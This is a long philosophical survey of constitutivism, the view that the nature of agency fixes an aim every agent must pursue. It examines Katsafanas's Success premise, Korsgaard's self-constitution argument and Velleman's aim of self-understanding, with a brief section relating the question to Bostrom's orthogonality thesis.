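# Constitutivism: can the nature of agency fix what an agent must aim at?

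## What it means for action to have a built-in aim

Constitutivism is a family of theories in moral philosophy about where reasons for action come from. An agent is anything that acts, and an action is something an agent does on purpose, such as walking to a shop, rather than something that merely happens to it, such as tripping on the way. Constitutivists hold that acting has a built-in aim or principle, which every agent takes on by acting, whatever else it wants. They think some of the norms for judging actions follow from this. Christine Korsgaard identifies the built-in element as the work of making oneself a unified agent, and David Velleman as the aim of understanding what one is doing. Paul Katsafanas proposes two aims: approving of one's action in a way that would survive learning more about its motives, and overcoming resistance.

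### Chess and the player who wants to lose

The standard example is chess. Katsafanas (2018) explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* that someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but doesn't try to checkmate the opponent, or at least to draw, is not really playing chess. Players can have other aims too, and may pass up a mate in two moves to prolong the game or try a new strategy. These other aims are optional, but a player who drops the aim of checkmate has stopped playing.

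The obvious objection is that people do play to lose, as a parent might against a small child. Katsafanas grants that such a person is playing chess, but he thinks this description leaves something out, just as it is true but unhelpful to say that someone at a job interview is talking. On his view, the player is engaged in a variant of chess, or a more complicated version of it, in which a further aim overrules the aim of checkmate. This reply seems good enough for chess, since it matters little how one classifies the parent. It would matter far more in a theory of action. If somebody appeared to act without the aim that a theory ascribes to all action, the theorist would need independent grounds for redescribing the case. Otherwise the claim that all action has the aim would be true only by stipulation.

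Katsafanas defines a constitutive aim in two parts. A type of attitude or event constitutively aims at a goal G if and only if:

- (i) every instance of the type aims at G, and
- (ii) aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of that type.

Strictly, (ii) already implies (i), and he says in a note that his argument depends on (i), the claim that the aim is always present. (ii) is a way of guaranteeing this. The guarantee is harder to get than it looks, because something can accompany every action without being what every action aims at. One critic of Katsafanas, in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, points out that every action probably uses some energy, yet nobody thinks that using energy is what makes it an action, or that people act in order to use energy.

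### From an aim to a reason for everyone

A constitutive aim is only a fact about an activity. To get from that fact to a claim about what anyone should do, Katsafanas adds a premise he calls Success: if something aims at G, then G is its standard of success, and G gives reasons for action. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A chess player has a reason to move her rook if the move brings her closer to checkmate, and a reason not to if it would put checkmate at risk. The same argument can be applied to action in general.

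1. Every action aims at G, because aiming at G is part of what makes it an action.
2. Whatever aims at G has G as its standard of success, and G gives reasons for action (Success).
3. So anyone who acts has a reason to do what would achieve G.
4. Every agent acts, so every agent has this reason, whatever its other desires and goals.

According to Katsafanas, any aim gives reasons, even one that a person adopts in the morning and drops by night. In this argument, then, an aim doesn't give reasons because it is inescapable, but its inescapability makes those reasons apply to everyone. They can still be outweighed. A chess player who notices that her house is on fire still has a reason to move her rook, but she has a much better reason to leave the board and call the fire brigade.

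The hardest premise to establish is the first, that action has a built-in aim. Chess has rules and a defined way of winning, but actions include robbing a convenience store, brushing one's teeth, flying to Chicago and deciding to take a nap, and it is far from obvious that these share any aim. Each constitutivist therefore begins with an account of what action is, and the rest of the theory is only as plausible as that account.

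Korsgaard's version does not need Success, because it does not start from an aim. Kantian philosophers tend to regard aims, like desires, as external to the will, and so to think that someone who acts on them is not fully self-governing. Korsgaard argues instead that action has a constitutive principle, a rule that must govern something for it to count as an action. She proposes the categorical imperative, Immanuel Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal law. She still needs a bridging premise, roughly that anyone who takes part in a practice with a constitutive principle should conform to that principle.

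Both versions must also distinguish being subject to a standard from meeting it. Luca Ferrero explains why in his entry on the subject in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). A player who slides a rook along a diagonal is no longer playing chess, whereas a player who blunders into checkmate has made a bad chess move. If the norms of action worked like the rule about rooks, anyone who broke them would fail to act, and so could not be criticised for acting badly. Constitutivists therefore say that aiming at the standard (or being subject to the principle) makes something an action, and that meeting it makes the action good. An action that aims at the standard but falls short is defective. Aim-based theories get this result easily, since one can aim at something without achieving it.

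### How much the view is supposed to deliver

Constitutivists differ widely over how many norms they expect to derive from the nature of action. The most modest version yields only the instrumental principle, which requires agents to take the necessary means to their ends when those means are known and available. This version rules out no ends and starts from a minimal account of action, in which someone wants one thing, sees that doing another would bring it about, and does it.

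Sharon Street, who writes about valuing rather than acting, asks for slightly more. She holds that anyone who values something must also value what they know to be the necessary means to it, and that the only standard for a person's values is whether they cohere with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) illustrates the consequence with Street's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. Street accepts that such a person would have reasons to torture people. Korsgaard does not. She makes the more ambitious claim that the nature of agency yields the core of ordinary morality, or what she calls "Enlightenment morality". Velleman, whose position falls between theirs, thinks the constitutive aim favours a moral way of life but does not require or guarantee one.

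A theory can easily derive substantive norms if it builds them into its definition of action. If driving is defined as operating a vehicle while trying to obey the traffic laws, it follows that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But people can drive without that aim, so the definition is wrong and the derivation proves nothing. Katsafanas therefore thinks the most interesting theory would start from an account of action that almost anyone could accept and still derive norms with some content.

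The appeal of such a theory comes from an old dispute about reasons. Suppose Allen wants to see a film and Betty does not. Allen has a reason to go to the cinema and Betty has none. Internalists about reasons generalize from such cases. They hold that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would promote a desire or aim that he has, or would have after deliberating properly. Now suppose that Allen has plenty of motives for murdering his uncle and none against it. Most people would say that he has a reason not to, and an internalist will struggle to agree. Externalists can easily agree, because they allow reasons that have no link to the agent's desires or aims. But they have to explain how such a reason could move Allen, a difficulty that Katsafanas takes from Bernard Williams. They also have to explain what kind of fact it could be. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values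 would have to be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

Constitutivists side with the internalists in tying reasons to aims, and then argue that there is one aim every agent must have. If that is right, some reasons apply to everyone, as the externalist wanted, without irreducible normative facts, meaning facts about what ought to be done that nothing else explains. Allen could not escape these reasons by having unusual desires. Whether they would include a reason to spare his uncle depends on what the aim is, and on the modest versions of constitutivism he may well have no such reason.

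### Does an aim give anyone a reason?

Success sounds harmless when the activity is chess. Katsafanas tests it on terrorism, which he stipulates to be the pursuit of a political goal by inflicting mass casualties on civilians. If aims give reasons, the terrorist has a reason to plant a bomb in a crowded place. Some philosophers refuse to say so, even with the proviso that better reasons outweigh it. Katsafanas distinguishes three principles that might connect an activity's constitutive aim with what a person should do:

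- (A) If someone is engaged in an activity that constitutively aims at an end, that person has a reason to achieve the end.
- (B) If someone is engaged in such an activity and has a reason to engage in it, that person has a reason to achieve the end.
- (C) Rationality requires anyone engaged in such an activity either to stop or to take the necessary and available means to the end.

Under (A), the terrorist has his reason. Under (B), he has it only if he had a reason to be a terrorist, and under (C), he can satisfy the demand by giving up terrorism.

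Katsafanas's argument uses (A), but he thinks it could work with (C) instead. A chess player can stop playing, but if nobody can stop acting altogether, (C) leaves only the demand to pursue the constitutive aim. The constitutivist would then have to explain how the requirements of rationality that (C) yields relate to reasons. (B) is a more serious threat because it implies that agents need a prior reason to act at all, and that every norm derived from action depends on their having one. Katsafanas replies that asking for such a reason may be incoherent, since whoever asks is already acting. David Enoch's example of a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the constitutive aim, challenges this reply.

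Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, asks why anyone should believe (A). He challenges the move from teleological facts, which concern what a thing is for or what it aims at, to normative ones. A ladder should have rungs so that people can climb it, and if someone asks why people should be able to climb it, the only answer is that this is what a ladder is. Constitutivists hope that the aim of agency will end questions about how to act in the same way. Silverstein argues, however, that a thing's function gives nobody a reason to do anything. A knife made of cotton is a bad knife, but that doesn't give a knife-maker a reason to use steel unless somebody needs to cut something. Similarly, we can say that sociopaths make excellent assassins without recommending them.

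He thinks aims do no better. If someone throws a piece of paper at a bin, the throw succeeds if the paper lands inside, because "success" just means achieving the aim. Whether there was any reason to throw it is a separate question. The history of the Success premise supports his view. In Katsafanas's 2013 book, as quoted in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, the premise is only that whatever a thing aims at is a standard of success for it, which is close to a definition. The 2018 version adds that the goal generates reasons, and the whole dispute is about that addition.

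The same critic offers a case to show how little reason an aim might provide. Some powerful economists spray a potion into the atmosphere, and from then on people cannot help striving in every action to maximise the satisfaction of their own preferences. It is hard to believe that this gives them weighty new reasons to maximise. A constitutivist could object that the new aim, though universal, is not what makes their behaviour action. Katsafanas cannot easily make this objection, because he has said that what matters is the aim's presence in every action, and that any aim gives reasons. He can reply that such reasons may be weak, but then the reasons that come from the constitutive aim may be weak as well.

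Katsafanas defends Success, the claim that people have reason to pursue their aims, as so minimal that people who disagree about everything else in ethics could accept it. Silverstein replies that however modest Success is, it is itself a norm, and constitutivists set out to explain practical norms from non-normative facts. He suggests a way to do without it. On his view, the aim that makes behaviour into action is also the aim of practical reasoning, which normally ends in an action or an intention. If reasons for action simply are the considerations that figure in successful practical reasoning, then the aim settles what counts as a reason and no further norm is needed. Silverstein admits that this identification is controversial. It faces a version of G. E. Moore's open question argument, on which one can accept any such account of the facts and still sensibly ask what one ought to do.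 Even so, it looks like the better option, because a constitutivist who keeps Success as a basic premise leaves one norm unexplained.

### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

None of these definitions refers to human beings, so the question also applies to artificial agents. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he distinguishes it from richer notions of rationality. A highly intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. If constitutivists are right that all agents share some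 substantive aim, and if a highly capable system has to be an agent in their sense, that aim may limit which final goals such a system could have. The most modest version of constitutivism sets no such limit, because a system that takes the necessary means to counting the sand already fully satisfies the instrumental principle.

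## Korsgaard on action as self-constitution

Korsgaard's theory is the most ambitious of the three, since she hopes to derive morality itself from the nature of action. In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she expanded into a book in 1996, Korsgaard (1992) begins by asking what could justify morality's demands when they are hard to meet. Suppose that Maya, a violinist, has promised to play at her friend Ruth's wedding, and an orchestra then offers her a well-paid solo on the same afternoon. We can easily explain why she feels bound by the promise: her parents taught her to keep her word, and people get on better when they can rely on each other. But Maya might stop feeling bound once she thought about an explanation of this kind. The satirist Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard says that this could be a reasonable account of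 how moral practices arose, but that nobody who believed it would go on giving up their heart's desire for the sake of morality. She wants an answer that Maya could believe and still feel bound by her promise.

In the lectures, Korsgaard looks for that answer in the human ability to reflect. In her later book, *Self-Constitution* (2009), she looks for it in what makes a movement an action. She argues in both that certain principles bind people because nobody can act without them.

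### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard describes other animals as attending to the world and acting on their desires without thinking about those desires. Human beings can turn their attention to a desire and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard calls this reflective distance. Maya, for example, feels a strong pull towards the solo. Once she notices the pull, it no longer settles what she will do, and she has to decide whether it gives her a reason.

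By Korsgaard's definition, a desire gives someone a reason if they can endorse acting on it after reflection. It is difficult to say what ends this reflection. If Maya endorses the desire because the solo would help her career, she can ask why her career matters, and then ask the same about each answer she gives.

Korsgaard takes her solution from Kant. A free will cannot take its law from outside itself, and for Kant even a person's own desires count as outside. Yet it needs some law, because a will that chose for no reason would not be choosing at all. So the will has to give itself a law, and the only requirement set in advance is that it be a law. As Korsgaard reads it, the categorical imperative requires only that a person's maxim qualify as a law. A maxim states both an act and its purpose, such as "I will play the solo in order to advance my career".

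This requirement is much weaker than what Korsgaard calls the moral law, under which a maxim passes only if every rational being could accept it as part of a workable scheme of cooperation. The categorical imperative leaves open how much a person's law has to cover. If Maya's law covers only the desire of the moment, she will treat each passing desire as a reason. If it covers the interests of her whole life, she will be some kind of egoist. It becomes the moral law only if it covers every rational being. So far, then, Maya may take the solo as long as she acts on some principle.

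Philosophers still argue about the image of stepping back. Pendlebury (2025) describes critics who think it makes a person's desires look like alien impulses, unconnected with her reasoning, although many of them doubt that Korsgaard means this. Maya's wish to play the solo is more than an urge, since it already includes the thought that the music is worth playing. Korsgaard can accept this, because her argument requires only that Maya can ask whether the wish gives her a good reason, and she can ask this about a considered wish as well as a craving.

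### What makes a movement one's own

When a friend lifts a person's arm, the person has not raised it herself. Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, compares two accounts of what must be different when she does raise it. On a naturalistic account, certain of her mental states must cause the movement. On a normative account, which Korsgaard finds in Kant, a person makes herself an agent by following certain principles, and a movement is her own when she chooses it in accordance with them. A difficulty for the naturalistic account, which looks simpler, is that a person's desires can also act on her as a force. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, insists that an action must come from the person, rather than from some force working on her or in her.

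If the person is something other than the forces in her, Korsgaard has to explain what she is. In the same essay, Korsgaard rejects what she calls the Combat Model, which she attributes to David Hume and in which reason and passion are independent sources of motivation. She prefers the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant and in which reason and passion have different jobs. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011), a long review of *Self-Constitution*, explains the idea with a political example. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, only a private individual has made the demand. If the foreign minister does, Canada has made it, because its constitution gives the minister that role. Within a person, desires propose actions and reason accepts or rejects them. When Maya reflects on her desire for the solo and decides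 to act on it, the action belongs to her as a whole, whereas a desire that bypasses her reason is only a force at work in her.

A country can act only because it has procedures of this kind, and Korsgaard thinks that a person, too, has to make herself into something that can act. She does so by choosing on principle, and she does it in every action, rather than once and for all before she begins. This is what Korsgaard calls self-constitution. In the 2009 book she defines acting as constituting oneself as the cause of an end. Garnett shows how she gets two requirements out of this definition:

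- **Efficacy.** The agent has to be the *cause* of the end, so she must take suitable means to it. Korsgaard connects this feature with the hypothetical imperative, Kant's version of the instrumental principle. If Maya decides to play the solo but never practises it, she falls short in efficacy.
- **Autonomy.** The agent *herself* has to be the cause, so her movements must result from her own activity and not merely from forces within her. Korsgaard connects this feature with the categorical imperative. If a craving for applause drives Maya to the concert hall without her ever endorsing it, she falls short in autonomy.

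Because Korsgaard derives both requirements from one definition, she has an answer to people who accept instrumental reasoning but are suspicious of morality. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) complains that most philosophers think it uncontroversial that people should take the means to their ends, but have not said why. If this requirement needs a foundation too, sceptics cannot treat it as obvious and ask for a justification of morality alone. They also cannot avoid both requirements by refusing to act, because "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action" (Korsgaard, quoted by Garnett).

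### Choosing with no generality at all

To show that autonomy requires the categorical imperative, Korsgaard has to rule out choosing without any principle, which she calls particularistic willing. Maya would be doing this if she took the solo because of her desire on this occasion, without thinking that anything about the desire or the offer would favour the same choice on another occasion. An agent who wills a maxim universally regards the act as worth doing for the sake of its end in all relevantly similar circumstances. Korsgaard calls such maxims "provisionally universal". Maya can will the maxim of keeping her promises universally even if she later comes across a case she hadn't thought of, so long as she then revises the maxim to fit.

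Garnett reconstructs the argument against particularistic willing as follows:

1. A being that identifies only with its incentives (the desires and inclinations that prompt it to act), and not with a principle of choice, is "a mere heap" of unrelated impulses and not an agent.
2. A particularistic willer can identify only with its incentives.
3. So a particularistic willer is not an agent.

Korsgaard supports the first premise by considering conflicts of desire. Maya wants to play the solo and to be at the wedding. If she decides between these desires by a principle that she regards as her own, the decision is hers. But if she regards the principle as one more force inside her, she is only watching three forces compete instead of two. In a footnote, Korsgaard imagines a particularistic willer who tries to stand apart from his incentives by saying of each one, "I am the one who acts on that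 incentive". He can't identify the incentive by its type, because types are general. He can only mean that he is acting on whatever incentive he is acting on now, and he learns nothing about himself from that.

Even if the argument succeeds, it excludes very little. Someone who always does what she most wants has a perfectly general principle, and Korsgaard counts her as an agent.

Garnett objects to the first premise. A person might identify with a higher-order desire, a desire about which of her desires to act on, and feel that it expresses who she is. Korsgaard could reply that the person can step back from this desire and see it as one more force, but the person can do the same with a principle. Korsgaard says elsewhere that the questioning stops at principles that are constitutive of rational activity. Garnett replies that she can't rely on this here, because the argument is supposed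 to prove that there are such principles.

Perhaps the premise means only that an agent must identify with something general, whether a principle or a desire. Garnett sees no good argument for this either, and he borrows a counterexample from Harry Frankfurt, who describes a mother deciding whether to give up her child for adoption. She concludes that the reasons favour adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers. She still thinks the reasons favour adoption, but she identifies with her desire to keep this child. She knows that other mothers have desires of the same type, but she has no wish for them, or for herself on another occasion, to act on those desires. Garnett compares her with a child who wants his own blanket and would not accept an identical one.

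It is hard to deny that this woman acts. Korsgaard could say that the woman is really treating "he is my child" as a reason, and so is willing something general after all. But Korsgaard would need independent grounds for this description, just as a theorist of chess needs them when describing the parent who plays to lose. Without such grounds, the argument shows only that anyone who acts for a reason commits herself to something general, not that every action is done for a reason.

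### Practical identity

If an agent does need a principle, Maya still has to find one. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard argues that she will find it in her conception of herself. When people deliberate, it seems to them that they are something over and above their desires, and that they do the choosing. So Maya will regard the principle by which she chooses as an expression of who she is.

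Korsgaard defines a practical identity as a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Most people have a jumble of these identities. Someone might be a Catholic, a mother and a psychiatrist. Each identity gives her reasons and obliges her not to do what it forbids. Korsgaard finds this idea in ordinary speech. "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" works as an instruction without the word "ought". People also say, "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

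This explains why giving up an identity can feel like ceasing to be oneself. Korsgaard notes that "integrity" originally meant oneness and now describes people who live up to their own standards. She thinks living up to them is what makes someone a single person. If Maya's life centres on being a loyal friend and she breaks her promise to Ruth, she may no longer be able to think of herself in the way that made her life seem worthwhile. Korsgaard compares losing a fundamental identity to being "dead or worse than dead", and says an obligation is unconditional when the agent would rather die than violate it. People therefore resist whatever threatens their practical identities, much as anyone with a goal has a motive to stop others from changing it.

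A promise to play at a wedding will seldom matter that much. Maya also values herself as a musician, which gives her a reason to accept the solo. Korsgaard offers no method for settling such conflicts in the lectures. She says her aim is to show where obligation comes from, not which obligations people have.

A more serious worry is that the argument so far doesn't tell anyone which identities to have. A mafioso, for example, may value himself as a loyal member of his gang. Korsgaard accepts that this leaves an element of relativism in her theory. People in some societies have identified themselves with their souls in the eyes of God, and in others with their reputations. Morality as we now understand it, she says, belongs to a world in which people identify themselves by their relation to humanity. To show that everyone has moral obligations, she has to find an identity that nobody can do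 without.

### The regress to valuing one's humanity

Korsgaard finds it by asking why any practical identity should matter. Maya keeps her promise because she is Ruth's friend, and she can ask why being a friend should give her reasons. The argument continues in five steps:

1. A reflective being cannot act without reasons.
2. Its reasons come from its practical identities, so it must treat some practical identity as a source of reasons.
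3. Maya needs such an identity because she is human, which here means that she is an animal with a reflective mind. Her humanity is therefore the source of all her reasons.
4. Once she has seen this, her particular identities will go on giving her reasons only if she also endorses the humanity that makes her need them.
5. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

Maya could stop being a violinist or even Ruth's friend, but she can't stop being an animal that needs reasons. Korsgaard illustrates the fourth step with communitarians, who argue that people need ties to particular communities. Anyone who argues this is making a plea on behalf of all human beings. He already thinks of himself as a human being with human needs, and he thinks it matters that he and others get what they need.

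Several philosophers deny that the regress has to end here. Sharon Street, as Katsafanas explains, agrees that a person can't value something while thinking there is no reason to value it, but she thinks the person's other values can provide the reason. Maya might value the promise because of the friendship, and the friendship because of other things she cares about, without anything further that supports all of these values. Samuel Kahn concludes in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* that neither the regress nor the argument from the freedom of the will can give an ethics of autonomy the foundation Korsgaard wants, though he leaves open whether other arguments could.

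The fourth step seems the most doubtful. A smoker wants a cigarette because he is addicted, but he may hate being addicted. Korsgaard could reply that the smoker can reject his craving as a reason, whereas nobody can reject the need for reasons and still act. The difference is real, but it shows only that Maya can't escape needing reasons. She might accept this as a fact about herself without thinking that being such a creature is valuable.

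Korsgaard limits what would follow if the regress did succeed. In a footnote, she says that accepting the laws of morality would not abolish Maya's other obligations, and that moral obligations need not always override them.

### Are reasons private?

Maya may value her own humanity and still not care about Ruth's. Korsgaard admits that consistency alone doesn't require her to care. Consistency requires Maya to agree that Ruth's humanity is a source of reasons for Ruth, just as Maya's own is for Maya, but she can agree to this and still treat Ruth's reasons as none of her business. Korsgaard calls someone who thinks this way an egoist. An egoist in this sense need not be selfish, but regards reasons as a kind of private property and so needs some special reason, such as friendship or a contract, to take account of anyone else's.

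Garnett quotes an example from *Self-Constitution* in which two people want the same object. One thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. If he is consistent, he grants that the other has just as good a reason to shoot him, and he concludes that he had better shoot first. His principle is universal but still leads to war. So even after extending her law to all rational beings, Korsgaard needs another premise to reach the moral law. The premise is that reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons can have force for others.

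Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no private language. Suppose that someone invents the name "S" for a sensation that she could never describe to anybody else. Whatever feels like S to her will count as S, so she can't use the word wrongly, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, involve a law that someone can disobey. In a single person, the thinking self lays down the law and the acting self obeys it or fails to. But Korsgaard argues that it must also be possible to bind another person in the same way that one binds oneself, just as a speaker must in principle be able to teach her words to others.

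She thinks that people do this constantly. If someone calls Maya's name in the street and she walks on, she is ignoring the caller, and she will probably feel that she should offer an excuse. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they reason together to one decision, rather than each working out a private answer and finding that the two match. Korsgaard's most forceful example, taken from Thomas Nagel, is of a person tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. In thinking this, he treats his own objection as a law for others. He is a law to them simply because he is a person, and the stranger is a person too. Ruth could put the same question to Maya about the wedding.

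Critics tend to find this the weakest step in the argument, and the comparison with language shows why. Korsgaard concedes that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could understand, not a personal one. By analogy, there can be no reasons that nobody else could understand, but Maya may still have reasons that apply only to her. A chess player understands why her opponent has a reason to capture her queen, but this gives her no reason to help.

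Nagel's question is harder to dismiss, because nearly everyone would resent being tormented. But a thoroughgoing egoist might hate the treatment and fight back without thinking that his tormentor had a reason to stop. Korsgaard replies that anyone who hears another's words as speech already acknowledges the speaker as someone, one person among others. The egoist can accept this, since he doesn't deny that other people exist and have reasons of their own. Nagel's argument therefore works against people who feel resentment in the usual way, but a constitutivist needs an argument that works against every agent.

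Even if Ruth's reasons count for Maya, that doesn't settle what Maya should do about them. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, admires Korsgaard's account of normativity but questions her reasons for rejecting consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its outcome. A consequentialist might agree that reasons are public and point out that the orchestra and its audience have reasons too. If they have more to lose than Ruth, Maya should apparently break her promise.

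### How unified must an agent be?

Korsgaard's argument in *Self-Constitution* relies less on language and more on unity. Katsafanas summarises its central steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Something is an action if and only if it is attributable to the agent as a unified whole.
2. It is attributable to the agent as a whole if and only if the agent's principle unifies her.
3. The categorical imperative is the only principle that fully unifies an agent.
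4. So the categorical imperative governs every action.

The argument depends most on the third premise. In its weak sense, the categorical imperative requires only that a person act on some principle, and a violinist who always puts her career first meets that requirement. To derive morality, Korsgaard needs a stronger kind of unity that this violinist lacks and only the moral law can provide. She also has to show that acting commits a person to full unity, because she allows that people with worse principles, whose souls have what she calls bad constitutions, are partly unified and can still act.

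Garnett thinks that Korsgaard moves from a weaker kind of unity to a stronger one without defending the change. She first counts agents as unified if they have an inner constitution that lets one part speak for the whole, and later only if that constitution is good at holding them together. But a thing can be united in one way and divided in another. Republican constitutions deliberately separate the powers of government, and nobody thinks them defective for that reason. Korsgaard would have to show that the unity morality brings is the same unity that action requires.

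Her best attempt concerns unity over time. In a case she takes from Derek Parfit, a young socialist Russian nobleman intends to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them, but expects to become more conservative with age. So he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, because he treats his later reasons as obstacles rather than reasons. In her view, a person acts as one agent over the years only if her reasons at one time have force for her at other times. "Shared normative force", as Garnett quotes her, "is the glue that holds an agent together". Reasons with this force already extend beyond the moment in which someone has them, and she thinks this makes them public.

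This is partly right. If Maya regarded every plan she had made last month as belonging to some earlier woman, she couldn't keep a promise to Ruth, and she also couldn't have a career or finish learning a concerto.

Garnett answers with a different nobleman, who believes that each nobleman has a reason to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This reason is private, since it gives nobody else a reason to help those serfs. But it applies to him throughout his life, so if he later keeps the land, he can judge himself irrational by his own principle. He doesn't need public reasons to hold himself to his plans. Garnett adds that even a virtuous person who foresaw her own moral decline might have a duty to plot against her later self, so a conflict between someone's present and later selves doesn't show that their reasons are private.

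Maya can give the same reply. She can treat her musical ambitions as binding on her at every age, and Ruth's reasons as binding only on Ruth. If she then plays the solo, she acts on a settled principle, takes effective means to her end, and keeps her plans consistent from year to year. Korsgaard has to say what is wrong with her as an agent, apart from breaking her promise.

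## Velleman on action as aiming at self-understanding

Velleman expects less from the nature of agency than Korsgaard does, and he begins with a fact about self-knowledge. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that people know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves do it. A woman walking to her office knows what she is doing without studying her feet or examining her motives, but she may learn that she is also humming only when she hears herself. Katsafanas calls her knowledge of the walk immediate, because she seems to need no evidence for it.

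Velleman explains this knowledge by appealing to a standing desire to know what one is doing. He thinks people satisfy this desire by forming an expectation about what they will do and then doing it. He concludes that every action aims at self-understanding.

### Two ways of catching a glass

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) compares two ways of catching a glass. In the first, a child knocks a glass off the table, and her father's hand shoots out and catches it before he has fully realised that it is falling. Later, an older child picks up the glass, smirks and calls "Here, catch!", and the father catches it on purpose. Both movements have the goal of saving the glass and both need hand-eye coordination, so neither feature can be what makes the second catch an action. Velleman thinks the difference is that the father consciously controls only the second catch.

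Velleman proposes that the father controls the deliberate catch by means of his awareness. He first accepts that he will put out his hand, and he puts it out partly because he has accepted this. In the reflex, his hand moves before he notices. The father might instead control his hand and be separately aware of it, or become aware of it by controlling it. But in either case he would have to learn what he was doing through perception or introspection, and Anscombe's observation would remain unexplained.

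A person who wants a true belief about his own next move can get one in two ways. He can wait and see what he does, or he can decide what to do and then do it. The second way may sound like wishful thinking, since beliefs are supposed to follow the facts, and it works only if he is inclined to do what he expects to do. Velleman thinks the desire for self-knowledge supplies this inclination. The desire holds him back from acting on his other motives until he has formed an expectation, and then gives him an extra motive to fulfil that expectation.

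Katsafanas illustrates this with coffee. Someone who knows that she would like a cup would understand what she was doing if she went to the kitchen and poured one, but would be baffled if she poured the whole pot down the sink. Her desire to know what she is doing therefore inclines her to pour a cup rather than empty the pot. She expects to pour a cup, and because the same desire inclines her to do what she expects, the expectation tends to fulfil itself. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, adds that she knows what she is doing now because she already knew what she was about to do.

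Such expectations can fail. A nervous speaker who tells himself that he is brave may become brave enough to speak, but a drinker who tells himself that he will refuse the next glass may drink it anyway. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, treats weakness of will as a failure of this sort. People get used to believing things about themselves before they are true, and they don't always notice when those beliefs have stopped coming true.

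### The argument from immediate knowledge

Katsafanas sets out the whole argument in five steps:

1. If an agent intentionally does something, she knows that she is doing it, and she knows this immediately.
2. The best explanation of (1) is that agents desire to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by forming self-fulfilling beliefs about what they will do. *(Inference to the best explanation.)*
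3. So a desire to know what one is doing is among the causes of every action, and having this cause is part of what makes something an action.
4. So action has the constitutive aim of knowing what one is doing.
5. By Success, the premise that aims give reasons, agents have reason to act in ways that promote knowledge of what they are doing.

The second step doesn't follow logically from the first. The reason to accept a desire that few people have noticed in themselves is that it would explain something they have noticed. Critics can therefore deny that agents always have this knowledge, or explain it in some other way.

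A well-known example from Donald Davidson supports the first kind of criticism. A man presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He does not know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. One could reply that he at least knows what he is trying to do, but this would weaken the first step.

Velleman gives a more general answer to awkward cases in his reply to Alfred Mele, who had complained that Velleman attends only to "full-blooded" actions. Velleman admits this. He thinks we count behaviour as action when it is close enough to certain paradigms, and that how close it must be depends on the context. In the paradigm cases, someone deliberates between possible futures and brings one about for a good reason. Velleman finds these cases far more puzzling than the human capacity for simple acts such as chewing gum.

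It is reasonable to begin with the clearest cases, but if the first step is true only of full-blooded actions, the argument gives nobody a reason to make sense of her gum-chewing. In *Constitutivism*, Katsafanas goes further and accuses Velleman of equivocating between a minimal account of action and a much more demanding one.

The other kind of criticism seems to me to be avoidable only at a price, because a simpler explanation of the knowledge is available.

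Someone who has decided to get coffee can expect to get it, since people usually do what they have decided to do. She doesn't seem to need a further desire for self-knowledge. Velleman would ask what a decision is, if it both gives her knowledge of what she will do and helps to bring it about. He thinks that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation of the kind he describes. His rival can answer that intentions move people to act without help from a desire to understand themselves.

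Velleman concedes that he has no deductive proof, and he defends his hypothesis by listing other things it would explain. One is how the future can seem open to someone deliberating. If she will do whatever she expects to do, she could form any of several expectations and be right. He also uses the hypothesis to explain how people can share an intention, and why a person's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms of formal decision theory. Preferences that satisfy the axioms can always be described in a unified way, which makes it easier for the person to understand herself. The case for the desire rests more on explanations like these than on the coffee drinker's knowledge, which the simpler account explains just as well.

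### From autonomy to intelligibility

In the 1996 essay, Velleman called the constitutive aim "autonomy", by which he meant conscious control of one's own behaviour. He soon gave this up, and in the introduction to the 2000 collection he disowned the end of the essay as "tortured" and "unworkable". As Silverstein explains, if autonomy were the standard of success for action, every autonomous action would be correct, and nobody could fully act and still get it wrong. Velleman now says action aims at self-understanding, or intelligibility. This standard leaves room for mistakes, because a person can try to make sense of what she is doing and fail.

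The mechanism changed less than the name, since conscious control already meant acting from knowledge of what one is doing. But knowing *what* one is doing seems to be less than understanding *why*, and Jonathan Dancy objected that Velleman slides from one to the other. Velleman replies that agents want a description of their action that also explains it. Suppose Dancy is in a shop buying yet another pair of shoes and wonders what he is doing. "Buying shoes I don't need" is accurate, but it wouldn't relieve his puzzlement.

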